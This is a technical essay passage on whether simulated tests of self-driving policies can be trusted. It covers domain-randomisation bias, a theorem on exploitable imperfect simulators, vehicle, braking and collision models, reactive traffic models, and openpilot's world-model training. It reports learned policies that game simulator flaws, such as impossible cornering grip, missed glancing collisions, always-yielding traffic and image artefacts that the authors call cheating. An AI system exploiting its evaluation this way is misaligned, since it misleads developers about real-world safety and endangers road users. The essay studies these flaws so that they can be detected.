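The difference between the average highest score and J(θ*) is never negative, where θ* is the policy with the best average score over the whole range and J(θ*) is that average. For any particular draw, the highest score is at least the score of θ*, because θ* is one of the policies compared. The average of the highest scores over all draws is therefore at least J(θ*), and it is higher whenever some draws favour another policy.

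The paper illustrates this with a passenger who is about to be shot straight up from a catapult and wants to fly as low as possible. The passenger can set the spring but does not know whether the catapult is on Mars or Venus. With settings based on 30 simulated draws, the best shot looks on average about 0.9 metres lower than the best shot actually possible.

Nobody can calculate the bias directly for a complicated policy, because the calculation requires the best possible policy and every possible setting. Muratore and colleagues estimate a related quantity, the optimality gap, defined as how far a particular policy falls short of the best average score. Their algorithm trains a candidate policy on one random set of simulators, then draws several new sets and trains a rival policy on each, starting from a copy of the candidate. It runs the candidate and each rival in that rival's simulators,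 with identical starting positions and sensor noise, and subtracts the candidate's score from the rival's. A large difference means that a policy fitted to those simulators could do much better there, so the candidate's training has not prepared it well for changes in the settings.

Sometimes the candidate beats the rival, which would make the gap negative. A negative gap is impossible in theory, so this result shows that the rival's training stopped short of the best policy. The algorithm then searches for another rival that does better in the same simulator and records a gap of zero if it finds none.

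The average of these differences is itself uncertain, so the algorithm resamples them. It draws a new list of the same length from the old one, with repeats allowed, takes the average, and does this many times over. The upper confidence bound on the gap is

2 × (average difference) − (a low percentile of the resampled averages).

If the average difference is 50 points and the fifth percentile of the resampled averages is 42, the bound is 58. Training ends when the bound falls below the developer's limit. Otherwise the algorithm draws more simulators and starts another round. This takes a lot of computation, because every round trains several rival policies that will not be deployed.

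The researchers tried their policies on two real machines. One tilts a plate to roll a ball to its centre, and the other moves a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright. They compared their method with another form of domain randomisation and with ordinary training in a single simulator that used the manufacturer's values. Each policy had 40 trials on the first machine and 10 on the second. The policies from ordinary training solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed all but two of the ball trials and every pole trial. The policies trained with varied settings worked in most cases.

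These results are strong evidence that a perfect score in one simulator can mean very little. They support the bound less strongly, because it covers only other simulators from the same range, and Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the real machine lies within that range. On the cart, all the policies showed a larger reality gap, which they attribute to effects missing from the model, such as wear on a plastic gear.

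A follow-up, *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, 2020), used scores from real trials to adjust the range of settings. Those scores add information from outside the simulator, which drawing more settings from the original range cannot do.

Mathematical guarantees for domain randomisation depend on the same assumption. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) analyses how far a policy trained on varied simulators falls short of the best possible policy for the real world. The shortfall grows only about as fast as the square root of the task's length if, among other conditions, the real world matches one of the simulators and the policy can get from any state to any other within a limited expected time. Without that last condition, the paper proves, the shortfall can grow in proportion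 to the task's length, the worst possible rate. A car cannot drive out of a serious crash, so the condition fails for the event that a safety test is about.

### A theorem about imperfect simulators

A developer might hope to build a simulator that is inaccurate but still ranks policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether this is possible. Its definition of exploitation compares two policies, A and B, in a simulator and in reality, with the same rewards in both. The simulator is exploitable if some pair satisfies

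J_sim(A) > J_sim(B) and J_real(B) > J_real(A),

where J is a policy's expected total reward. This is a rank reversal, a pair of policies that simulation and reality put in opposite order. It is a broader idea than a simulator exploit, since A need not do anything strange. It might be a good policy to which the simulator is slightly too kind.

The main theorem treats a policy as a list of probabilities, one for each action in each situation. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy and every policy whose probabilities differ from it by small enough amounts. On such a set, a simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as reality does, or unless either the simulator or reality gives every policy the same score. Restricting the choice to good policies does not help, because the result also holds within the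 set of nearly optimal policies.

The proof considers small changes to a policy. One direction of change raises the simulated score fastest, and one raises the real score fastest. If these directions differ for some policy, a small change to it can raise the simulated score and lower the real one, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If the directions agree for every policy, the two rankings are identical. The rest of the proof rules out exceptions, using the fact that the score is a ratio of two polynomials in the probabilities.

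The theorem does not cover a fixed list of 100 candidates, because such a list contains no open subset. A simulator might rank all 100 correctly, and the paper gives an example with three policies that every possible simulator ranks correctly. The theorem also does not strictly cover every neural network, because a network with fewer parameters than the list of probabilities requires cannot make every small change to those probabilities.

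Many reversals are also too small to matter, so the paper adds a tolerance, ε. A reversal counts only if the simulator prefers A by more than ε and reality prefers B by more than ε. Whether such a reversal is possible depends on how far ahead the score looks. The score multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so distant rewards count less. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, reversals larger than ε are impossible up to a horizon of

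H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

Here δ is the model error. For each situation and action, compare the probabilities that the simulator and reality give to every possible next situation, and add up the amounts by which the simulator's are too high. The largest such total is δ. With a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 0.001, the formula gives

H = [2 + √4,000] / 2 ≈ 33 steps,

or 3.3 seconds at ten steps per second. The highest possible score at that horizon is also about 33, so a tolerance of 1 is roughly 3% of it. Greater accuracy extends the horizon slowly. A tenfold reduction in the error, to 0.0001, gives about 101 steps. An effective horizon of 20 seconds would require an error of about 1 in 40,000.

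The guarantee covers the worst case, so a large reversal beyond the safe horizon is possible but not certain, and a particular driving simulator may do much better. The paper includes a two-state problem that reaches the limit exactly, so nobody can improve the formula without further assumptions. The theorem does not show that training will find a reversed pair, or that a reversed pair involves a crash. It also applies to problems with a finite number of situations and actions, whereas a car's position and speed vary continuously.

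The formula is hard to apply to an ordinary physics simulator because of how it measures error. Suppose the simulator always puts the car at 10.00 metres, and the real car always ends up at 10.01. If these count as different situations, the simulator's prediction never matches the real outcome, and δ is 1, the largest possible value. An error of one centimetre then limits the safe horizon to two steps. One serious mistake about ice would have the same effect in a simulator that is perfect everywhere else.

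The theorem is more useful as a warning about accuracy figures, because a simulator can predict most movements well and still rank two policies in the wrong order. Consistent with this, Gu and colleagues found in experiments with learned models of vehicle motion that prediction accuracy alone does not fully determine whether a model is suitable for reinforcement learning. They recommend also judging a model by the policies it produces.

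### How closely driving resembles the evolved creatures

None of this shows that a driving policy will behave like a block creature that knocks its own corners together. Experience on the road cannot settle the question yet. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the overwhelming majority of studies that trained driving policies by deep reinforcement learning were conducted only in simulation. For now, the comparison between driving policies and evolved creatures rests on argument, and there are good objections to it.

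For most of the distance they cover, cars stay far from the physical limits that evolved creatures exploited. Sisask and colleagues penalise any acceleration above 3 metres per second squared, while tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.9 could supply nearly 9. A policy that brakes at 3 would stop in the same distance even if the simulator overstated the grip and the real coefficient were only 0.5. Slow movements also gain very little from integration errors.

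But collisions do not come mainly from ordinary driving. Wu and colleagues point out that most logged kilometres consist of steady lane following, gentle curves and routine stops, while rare events largely determine whether a vehicle is ready for the road. In an emergency stop, as in the earlier braking example, a small error in the simulated grip can determine whether the car hits a pedestrian. The objection therefore holds for claims about smooth motorway cruising but not for claims about emergency braking or swerving. It also assumes that the policy drives like a person, but the early Tartu policies took corners at impossible speeds. Nor does it cover errors in simulated traffic or images, which a policy can exploit even at walking pace.

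Some vehicles have a safeguard outside the policy. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, describes a separate safety layer that checks the learned policy's proposed paths for collisions and violations of other basic constraints before the truck follows one. Such a layer could stop the truck from acting on an exploit learned in simulation, provided the layer's predictions do not contain the same error as the simulator. A developer who relies on such a layer should say whether it was switched on during the simulated test.

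A collision usually ends the test, which prevents a car from gaining anything through repeated impacts, as Cheney's soft robots did when they drew energy from thousands of small impacts with the ground. This safeguard works only if the simulator detects every collision, stops the run and counts it as a failure. Some simulators do not meet these conditions. In the Tartu simulator, each car has its own collision penalty, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a collision with another vehicle ends the car's run only if the penalty is at least 0.5. About half of the cars therefore drive on after hitting another vehicle during training. In Wu and colleagues' simulator, users can choose what happens after a collision, and the options include stopping the car or removing it.

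Ending the run at a collision also means a policy gains more when the simulator misses one. If a policy passes a parked car so closely that the two cars would touch in reality, but the simulator doesn't detect the contact, the policy can finish its route. Training would favour it over a policy that slows down and leaves more room. Tyres are an exception to the whole argument, because they touch the road throughout the run and a policy can continuously benefit from any error in how that contact is simulated.

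The last objection is that a driving policy cannot redesign its body. Cheney's robots evolved fewer cells, which gave them longer time steps, and Sims's creatures could grow any parts that helped them when twitched. A driving policy controls a car with a fixed mass and wheelbase, and usually with a fixed time step. This does rule out one group of exploits and greatly reduces how many strange possibilities the search can reach.

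A fixed body doesn't rule out exploits that work through control alone. The Khepera robots had fixed bodies, and their networks still came to depend on exact turns or exaggerated noise. Feldt's programs, which controlled only brake pressure, are another example. A driving policy can also make unrealistically abrupt movements if the simulator allows them. The Tartu policies choose a steering angle every tenth of a second from a list ranging from 38 degrees left to 38 degrees right. Unless something else limits the steering speed, a car could swing its wheels from one extreme to the other in a single step, much faster than a real steering system could. Wu and colleagues make abrupt changes in acceleration harder because the policy controls only how quickly a car's acceleration changes, and the simulator limits that rate.

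## Checking how the simulator models tyres, braking and collisions

A simulator's vehicle model determines whether the simulated car can stop or swerve in ways no real car could. Some models have no tyres, while others simulate every spring in the suspension. Readers can usually find out from the documentation which model a test used, then work out with a little arithmetic which impossible manoeuvres it allows.

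### From a moving point to a full car

The simplest model moves the car exactly along the path the policy planned. nuPlan, a benchmark built from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving, offers this as an option called perfect tracking, which *CaRL* (2025) describes as teleporting the car. Nothing limits acceleration or steering, so the car can follow a path with a right-angled corner at full speed.

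The kinematic bicycle model, with its one front and one rear wheel, is the most common step up. *The Hybrid Extended Bicycle* (2023) gives it in this form, for a car with position (x, y), speed v, heading ψ and steering angle δ:

dx/dt = v·cos(ψ + β)

dy/dt = v·sin(ψ + β)

dψ/dt = v·cos β·tan δ / (l_f + l_r)

β = arctan(l_r·tan δ / (l_f + l_r))

Here l_f and l_r are the distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles, and β is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction its centre of gravity moves. These equations stop the car from jumping sideways or turning on the spot. But they don't include mass or friction, so a given steering angle produces the same curve at 5 metres per second as at 50, and on ice as on dry asphalt.

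The model is accurate enough for gentle driving. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) puts the limit at a sideways acceleration of 0.5μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 metres per second squared, based on a comparison of the steering angles that this model and a much more detailed one needed to follow the same curves. The limit is 4.4 metres per second squared when μ is 0.9 and 2.5 when μ is 0.5. The Tartu researchers penalised acceleration above 3, so driving they considered comfortable would stay within the model's limit on a dry road but could exceed it on a slippery one.

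A dynamic bicycle model adds mass and tyre forces. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, write it as

m·(dv_y/dt + v·r) = F_f + F_r

I·dr/dt = a·F_f − b·F_r

where m is the car's mass, v_y its sideways speed, r the rate at which it turns and I its resistance to turning. F_f and F_r are the sideways forces from the front and rear tyres, and a and b are the distances to the two axles. A tyre produces sideways force by slipping, which means that it travels at a slight angle to the direction it points. In the simplest tyre model the force is proportional to this angle, so it grows without limit. A real tyre obeys the friction circle,

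√(F_x² + F_y²) ≤ μ·F_z,

where F_x is the braking or driving force, F_y the sideways force and F_z the load pressing the tyre onto the road. Braking and steering therefore share one supply of grip. With a friction coefficient of 0.9, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared has only about 5.4 left for turning.

A developer can correctly call a model "dynamic" even if its tyres have unlimited grip, so an evaluator should check that the model includes a friction circle or an equivalent limit. A model without one is reliable only at low accelerations. *Model Validity in Observers* (2025) cites two earlier works that restrict such models to 0.2 g and 0.4 g.

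A full multi-body model calculates the movement of the body and of each wheel separately. Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026) built one of a race car for *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*. It has 14 independent ways of moving and tracks 35 changing quantities. It includes springs, dampers, anti-roll bars, the engine and the steering delay, so it can reproduce how weight shifts between the wheels in a corner, which a bicycle model leaves out. It omits small changes in the suspension's geometry. Such a model needs a lot of data about the car, and the team had no tyre data, so they had to estimate it from recorded driving.

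### Models and time steps in current simulators

nuPlan accepts any series of positions as a plan, whether or not a car could follow it. Its designers therefore require a controller between the plan and the car, partly to "prevent users from cheating", as they put it in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024). The standard controller steers a kinematic bicycle along the planned path. A run lasts 15 seconds at ten steps per second, according to *CarPlanner* (2025), and *nuPlan-R* (2025), a variant with more realistic traffic, keeps the same vehicle model. *Closing the Loop* (2025) credits this arrangement with ensuring that the car cannot follow physically infeasible paths. That is right about sideways jumps, but the bicycle equations do not rule out cornering too fast.

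The controller can also make the score too low. *CaRL* replayed the human driver's path in nuPlan, and the path scored 93.5 out of 100 with the standard controller and about 96.4 with perfect tracking. With the standard controller, the simulated car lost nearly three points because it followed the path imprecisely.

NAVSIM runs its kinematic bicycle model for a shorter time. In the benchmark's first version, the policy plans once, and the simulator carries out the plan for a few seconds without showing the policy what happens. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore classes this version as an open-loop test. The second version adds a follow-up stage with new images that depend on what the car did in the first stage.

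CARLA models the car in more detail. For years it used NVIDIA's physics engine, PhysX. According to its documentation, PhysX calculates the load on each tyre from the compression of the suspension spring. It then calculates the tyre's force from the load, friction, steering angle and wheel rotation, and the combined forces move a single rigid body. CARLA switched its vehicles to a different engine, Chaos, in *release 0.10.0* (2024).

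Such a change can alter the steering as well as the suspension. A comment in CARLA's source code explains that Chaos squares the steering command by default, which suits a game controller. A command of 0.1 then turns the wheels by about 1% of their range instead of 10%, and a policy trained on the old response could not get round a corner. CARLA's programmers switched the squaring off. A test report should name the simulator's version, because the same car can respond differently to the same commands in another version.

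By default, CARLA allows ten physics steps of up to 0.01 seconds per time step, enough to cover 0.1 seconds. If a tester chooses a longer time step without raising these limits, the physics falls behind the simulated clock.

Research simulators differ widely in physical detail. The one by Li and colleagues models the car as a kinematic bicycle and moves it in steps of a quarter of a second. In *DynLimit*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulate driving near the limits of grip, so they calculate the physics every thousandth of a second and include the friction circle, weight transfer and a lag in the steering. They deliberately did not fit the model to any particular car, so it is useful for comparing controllers but cannot show how a given vehicle would behave.

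### Swerves no tyre could produce

A car that follows a curve of radius R at speed v has a sideways acceleration of v²/R. At 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h, a curve with a 20-metre radius needs

15² / 20 = 11.3 metres per second squared.

Tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.9 can supply a lateral acceleration of at most 0.9 × 9.81, or about 8.8 m/s². If a turn requires more than that, a real car would slide wide, but a kinematic bicycle model without a grip limit would complete the turn without sliding.

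Such a simulator allows much tighter turns. Li and colleagues use the dimensions of a Renault Zoe, with a wheelbase of 2.59 metres and a maximum steering angle of 35 degrees. At 15 metres per second, full steering lock would give a sideways acceleration of about 6 g. They noticed that their model could corner at several g and added a limit on sideways acceleration. Such a limit is simple to add, and an evaluator can ask whether a simulator has one.

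If a simulator gives tyres too much grip, a policy can learn to swerve later than a real car safely could. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second has to move 2 metres sideways to miss an obstacle, ignoring the time it needs to build up the turn and straighten out. At the simulator's sideways acceleration of 11.3 metres per second squared, the car can start to swerve 8.9 metres before the obstacle. On a real dry road, where it can reach 8.8 metres per second squared, it has to start 10.1 metres before. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.6, it has to start 12.4 metres before. A policy that learned the simulator's distance would hit the obstacle on either road.

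The score may do little to discourage this. In nuPlan, comfort has a weight of 2 out of 16 in the averaged part of the score, so a violent swerve removes at most an eighth of that part. An at-fault collision can reduce the whole score to zero. A policy trained on such a score would learn to prefer the swerve.

The early Tartu policies are a documented case of driving policies exploiting unlimited grip during training.

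A detailed vehicle model can still contain such errors. Chandra Shekar and colleagues used CARLA to test a learned controller for the J-turn, a stunt in which a car reverses at speed, spins halfway round and drives off forwards. The simulated car reached a sideways acceleration of about 4.9 g, which no tyre can produce on asphalt. The researchers also had a real Mini Cooper perform two J-turns in an empty car park. It turned through 179 and 171 degrees, close to the simulated average of 182. However, its body leaned by 2.6 and 1.9 degrees, while the simulated body leaned by only about 0.25 degrees despite a much larger sideways acceleration. Comparing only the final headings would have made the simulator look accurate.

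The simulated runs were more than twice as fast, which explains part of the difference in acceleration. The higher speed cannot explain why the simulated car leaned less while cornering harder, and the researchers suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. They report a defect in the simulator but do not show that the controller exploited it. The controller could have done so, because its developers refined it through simulated trials.

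The same tests exposed a problem with how runs begin. Across 1,152 simulated trials, the researchers varied the weather, the controller's settings and the wait between placing the car in the scene and starting the manoeuvre. No trial succeeded after a half-second wait, probably because the car was still settling on its springs. Longer waits gave success rates of 17 to 27%. The error made this controller look worse, but it would be hard to predict whether it would make another policy look better or worse.

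Rain lowers friction, which should matter a great deal in a skidding manoeuvre, yet the success rate was 22.6% in rain and 20.1% in clear weather. An evaluator who sees a result like this should check that the weather setting changes the tyre forces.

### Late braking and delayed brakes

The shortest stopping distance on a level road is v²/(2μg). From 15 metres per second this gives

225 / (2 × 0.9 × 9.81) = 12.7 metres

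with a friction coefficient of 0.9, and 22.9 metres with 0.5. A policy that had learned to start braking 12.7 metres before an obstacle would still be travelling at 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h, when it reached one on the slippery road.

Both distances are correct only if the brakes work at full strength immediately. In a real car, the policy needs time to compute and the brakes need time to build up pressure. The car travels 1.5 metres in every tenth of a second of delay. With a total delay of 0.3 seconds, the policy that brakes at 12.7 metres hits the obstacle at about 32 km/h even on the dry road. Leaving out the delay is almost as bad here as mistaking a slippery road for a dry one.

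Delay also matters in gentler driving. Sagmeister and colleagues compared their race-car model with a version whose steering, engine and brakes responded instantly. Most of the simplifications they tried had less effect on the car's path at lower accelerations, but the effect of leaving out the delays did not shrink. NVIDIA says AlpaSim includes settings for artificial delays, so an evaluator can ask what values the tester chose and whether anyone measured them on the real vehicle.

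Some simulators put a fixed limit on braking instead of modelling friction. Li and colleagues use 8 metres per second squared, which gives a stopping distance of 14.1 metres from 15 metres per second. That is cautious for dry asphalt but too optimistic for a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.6, where the car needs 19.1 metres. They also limit cornering separately, which could introduce another error. If a simulator allows 8 metres per second squared each for braking and cornering, a car that does both at once can reach a total of 11.3, more than dry tyres can supply. The simulator would then reward braking hard in the middle of a swerve, which could easily make a real car lose control.

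Evidence that driving policies exploit errors in simulated braking is less direct than the evidence for cornering. It is reasonable to infer from the Tartu experiments that policies would also brake late, because the same missing grip limit would allow it and the same reward for quick progress would encourage it.

### Contacts between two checks

Many simulators represent each road user as a rectangle and record a collision when two rectangles overlap. If the simulator checks for overlap ten times a second, a car at 15 metres per second moves 1.5 metres between checks. If its corner clips another car and the rectangles overlap for 0.04 seconds, there is a 60% chance that the whole contact falls between two checks and the run counts as a pass.

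The simulator is much less likely to miss a full frontal collision. Without contact forces, a car 4.5 metres long would take 0.3 seconds to drive over a fixed point, and at least three checks would fall within that time. Missed collisions will therefore mostly be glancing ones, such as a clipped corner or rear bumper, so the gap between checks favours controllers that make very close passes.

The remedy is a swept test, which checks the whole area a vehicle covers between one step and the next. Li and colleagues use one, and they need it because their steps last a quarter of a second, long enough for a car at 15 metres per second to move 3.75 metres. Xiao and colleagues do not use one, but they record events every hundredth of a second, and the same car moves only 15 centimetres in that time.

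Test results also depend on how the simulator defines a collision. A rectangle drawn around the bodywork leaves out the door mirrors. In Li and colleagues' simulator, roadside objects consist of many small blurred blobs reconstructed from recordings, and the simulator registers a collision only when more than 50 of these are inside the car's outline. It counts only blobs between 0.3 and 2.5 metres above the ground, presumably to prevent false alarms from the road surface, so hitting a kerb or a low bollard does not count.

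*A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites work on the indoor robots that learned to slide along simulated walls. The correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.603 with sliding switched on, and rose to 0.875, out of a maximum of 1, after the researchers changed the collision response. The parallel with driving is loose, because a car's run usually ends when it touches a wall. Still, the arithmetic implies that driving policies could exploit missed contacts, and the swept test takes so little computation that developers have little excuse for leaving it out.

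### Predicting manoeuvres the model has not seen

Only measurements on the real vehicle can show that a simulator's grip limit is right, since documentation can show only that the limit exists. The developer should record the vehicle braking from several speeds and responding to sudden turns of the steering wheel, then repeat both tests on a slippery surface. They then fit the model's friction, tyre stiffness and delays to some of these recordings and use the fitted model to predict the rest.

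Testing on separate recordings is essential, because two errors can cancel out in the data used for fitting. Suppose a car has a friction coefficient of 0.9 and a brake delay of 0.2 seconds. From 15 metres per second it stops in 12.7 + 3.0 = 15.7 metres. A developer who leaves out the delay can match this distance by setting the friction coefficient to 0.73, but the model will then predict the wrong stopping distances at other speeds.

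| Speed | Real stopping distance | Model without delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.4 m | 1.7 m |
| 15 m/s | 15.7 m | 15.7 m |
| 30 m/s | 57.0 m | 63.0 m |

The model's stopping distance is 6 metres too long at motorway speed and about 70 centimetres too short at 18 km/h, a typical speed near pedestrians.

Sagmeister and colleagues have published one of the most detailed comparisons between simulation and a real vehicle. Their self-driving race car completed a lap of the Monza circuit in June 2023 at up to 267 km/h. They then gave the same control software the same target path in simulation, with 30 runs for each of eight versions of the vehicle model. They measured the car's largest sideways deviation from the target path.

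The full model's average deviation was about 0.1 metres from the real value. Leaving out the transfer of weight between the wheels doubled the error to 0.2 metres. A single-track model, which merges the left and right wheels like the bicycle models, had an error of 0.3 to 0.4 metres, more than 40% of the real deviation. Every version except one with 10% less tyre grip predicted that the car would stay closer to its path than it really did, so the errors would mostly lead to false confidence.

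The team then changed the speed of the simulated lap. They had no matching real laps, so they could only compare the simpler versions with their full model. Near the limits of grip, reducing the tyres' grip by 10% had more than 18 times the effect of any simplification. A developer with a limited budget should probably measure friction carefully before modelling the suspension in detail.

This study does not complete the procedure, because the team fitted the model to the same lap they used for the comparison. It also covers only one lap by one very stiff race car, with control software designed to cope with disturbances. The models might have differed more with less robust software.

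Other teams have made similar comparisons on race tracks. *Spatial Envelope MPC* (2025) fed a human driver's recorded inputs into a vehicle model, and on one stretch of track the simulated path stayed within 45 centimetres of the real one. In *High-Fidelity Multi-Body Simulator for Autonomous Racing* (2026), the simulated car's rear wheels began to slide slightly too early in a corner because turbo lag made the real engine respond more slowly than the simulated one. Replaying recorded inputs tests the vehicle model alone, while running the control software shows how much the software's corrections hide or worsen the model's errors.

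Whether a simulator error is acceptable depends on the safety claim being made. An error of 45 centimetres hardly matters if the policy passes parked cars with a metre to spare, but it makes a simulated pass with 30 centimetres of clearance worthless as evidence. Published studies seldom relate the size of the error to the safety claim. Only 61 of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped report more than one kind of measurement, such as vehicle motion together with safety outcomes.

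The developer in the invented test report could relate the vehicle model's error to the collision count by sorting the 9,996 collision-free runs by their smallest clearance. If the model is accurate to 45 centimetres and 50 of those runs came within that distance of another road user, the simulator cannot show whether the policy would have collided 4 times, 54 times or somewhere in between.

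## Checking the simulated traffic and camera images

A driving policy can exploit errors in the simulated traffic and camera images as well as in the simulated tyres and brakes. It can earn a good score because the other simulated drivers always give way, or because flaws in the images reveal which way to steer. Both errors can inflate the score even at low speed and with gentle braking, so a better vehicle model would not fix them.

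### Drivers who replay and drivers who yield

Log replay mostly produces false alarms, but it can also produce false confidence. Suppose a driver in the recording braked to let the camera car merge. The replayed car brakes at the same moment in every run, so the policy has a gap to merge into even if it never signalled. A real driver who saw no signal might have closed the gap.

Many simulators therefore use traffic that reacts, and the usual rule is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, published in 2000. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, give a following car's acceleration under this model as

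dv/dt = a·[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

where v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, a the greatest acceleration, s the gap to the car ahead, and δ an exponent, usually 4. The gap the driver wants, s*, is

s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

where s₀ is the gap at a standstill, T the time gap while moving, Δv the speed at which the car is closing on the one ahead, and b a comfortable rate of braking.

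A driver with a = 1.5 and b = 2 metres per second squared, v₀ = 20 metres per second, s₀ = 2 metres and T = 1.5 seconds holds a steady speed when travelling at 15 metres per second, 30 metres behind the next car. If a tested car then cuts in 8 metres ahead at 10 metres per second, the desired gap jumps from 24.5 to 46 metres, and the formula gives braking of about 49 metres per second squared, or 5 g. If the simulator caps braking at 8 metres per second squared, the following car still slows to 10 metres per second after closing only 1.6 metres, and stays more than 6 metres clear.

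A human driver needs time to react. After a one-second delay, the gap has shrunk to 3 metres, and firm braking just avoids a collision. After 1.5 seconds, only half a metre remains, and the cars collide. The simulated driver always reacts instantly, so a policy that cuts in gets ahead sooner and isn't penalised for the risk. Training will favour cutting in for the same reason that it favours late braking.

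The IDM formula accounts for only one other vehicle, the car directly ahead. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Planners Meet Reality* that IDM cars therefore ignore a vehicle trying to merge from the next lane, then brake too hard once it is in front of them. This helps a policy that forces its way in, because IDM cars never speed up to keep it out, and hurts one that waits for a gap, because they never slow down to let it in.

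### The same planners among learned drivers

To measure how much this matters, Hagedorn and colleagues scored 13 planners (programs that choose the car's path, some learned and some written by hand) in nuPlan, first among IDM cars and then among cars driven by SMART. SMART is a neural network trained on recorded traffic. It chooses each vehicle's next half-second movement from a vocabulary of movements, much as a language model chooses the next word. Over eight seconds, its cars were on average 0.75 metres from where the recorded cars had been, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM cars.

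Nearly every score fell on nuPlan's ordinary scenes. Planners that imitate human drivers lost an average of 5.2 points out of 100, planners that combine learning with rules lost 3.3, and purely rule-based planners lost 2. The planners' order hardly changed, although Hagedorn and colleagues write that IDM distorts rankings. By their rounded scores, one of the 78 pairs of planners swapped places on the ordinary scenes, and two did on a set of hard scenes.

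*nuPlan-R* made the same kind of comparison on the same hard scenes, but with a different learned traffic model, and got a very different result. The two studies agree to within about 1.5 points under IDM, so most of the disagreement must come from the learned traffic models.

| Planner, on hard scenes | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | nuPlan-R traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver's recorded path | 69 | 64 | 86 |
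| PDM-Closed (rules) | 76 | 74 | 67 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 59 | 58 | 73 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68 | 63 | 76 |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 85 | 82 | not tested |

With nuPlan-R's traffic, both imitation planners overtake PDM-Closed, which had beaten them comfortably among IDM cars. With SMART they stay behind it.

The human driver's path is a useful control because someone drove it, presumably without crashing. Its low score among IDM cars mostly reflects how far the simulated traffic departs from the recorded traffic, although a replayed path cannot respond to other vehicles and will score lower in any traffic that reacts. In nuPlan-R, only the vehicles that interact most with the tested car use the learned model, and the rest repeat their recordings. The score of 86 suggests that this traffic stays close to the recording, which would favor planners that imitate human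 drivers.

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, offer a further explanation for such shifts, which is that some scores reward a car for staying near the recorded human path, whether or not that is the better choice. They used 150 scenes in another simulator to test a controller that does not imitate people. It matched the human driver on average across 16 safety and traffic rules, but was 10 percentage points behind on two rules that measure likeness to the recording. They did not test the explanation on nuPlan itself.

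A lower score among learned drivers does not prove that a planner exploited the IDM. CaRL, which trained among IDM cars, lost only 3 points on the ordinary scenes and 3 on the hard ones. Five of the six imitation planners lost more on the ordinary scenes, and their average loss on the hard ones was about the same as CaRL's. Passive traffic seems to inflate nearly every planner's score. In ten lane changes in dense traffic, CaRL's score fell from 66 to 29. But PlanTF, which had never trained among IDM cars, fell from 74 to 42, and a safe lane change was often impossible in those scenes.

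Distelzweig and colleagues have clearer evidence that a policy can come to depend on the traffic it trained with. They trained policies by self-play for 100 billion steps and tested saved versions on 1,000 busy scenes. A policy trained with a simple reward caused almost no collisions among copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times as high among IDM cars, and further training did not steadily reduce that rate. They say that Gigaflow's method, which gives the copies many different driving styles, is highly effective against this problem but takes an enormous amount of training.

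The dependence was not visible in the overall score. That score fell by 24% when IDM cars replaced the copies, but the score of a plain IDM planner, which had not been trained, fell by 27%. The difference showed up in the collisions. The rankings also changed with the traffic. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed beat the self-play policy 64 to 58 among IDM cars but lost 55 to 58 among aggressive ones.

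An imitation planner's score can also depend on how closely the simulated traffic resembles its training data. According to *CaRL*, Diffusion Planner scores 90 under log replay, which resembles the recordings it learned from, and 83 among IDM cars. The paper's reinforcement-learning planner scores about 91 in both.

### Steering by the flaws in an image

The company comma.ai develops openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software for ordinary cars. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) describe training openpilot's steering policy in two simulators built from recorded video.

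The first simulator takes a recorded frame and an estimated distance to each point in it, then redraws the scene from the simulated car's position. The redrawn images contain visible flaws, or artefacts. Errors in the estimated distances distort objects, the program has to fill in whatever the original camera did not capture, and at night the lighting looks wrong from the new angle. The artefacts grow as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path, so the researchers typically kept it within 4 metres of that path.

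This link between artefacts and displacement gave the policy a shortcut. During training, a second network that is given the recorded future supplies the correct action, which brings a displaced car back towards a path a human would take. When the simulated car is a metre too far left, the image contains the artefacts of a one-metre shift and the correct action is to steer right. The policy can learn to steer right in response to those artefacts without learning to find the lane. Goff and colleagues report that their policy did use the artefacts to predict its action, which they call cheating. They do not report how much of its steering depended on them.

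Images from a real camera contain no such artefacts. A policy that relied entirely on the artefacts would recover perfectly in the simulator but fail to detect that it was drifting on a real road. It would have learned to rely on them while being trained only to copy the correct action, with no reward for speed or distance. The danger therefore extends to policies that learn by imitation inside a simulator.

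To block the shortcut, the researchers limited how much information the policy could take from an image. One network reduces the camera images to a list of numbers called features, and a second turns the last two seconds of features into steering. During training they added random noise to the features. A feature can then carry at most

½·log₂(1 + S/N) bits

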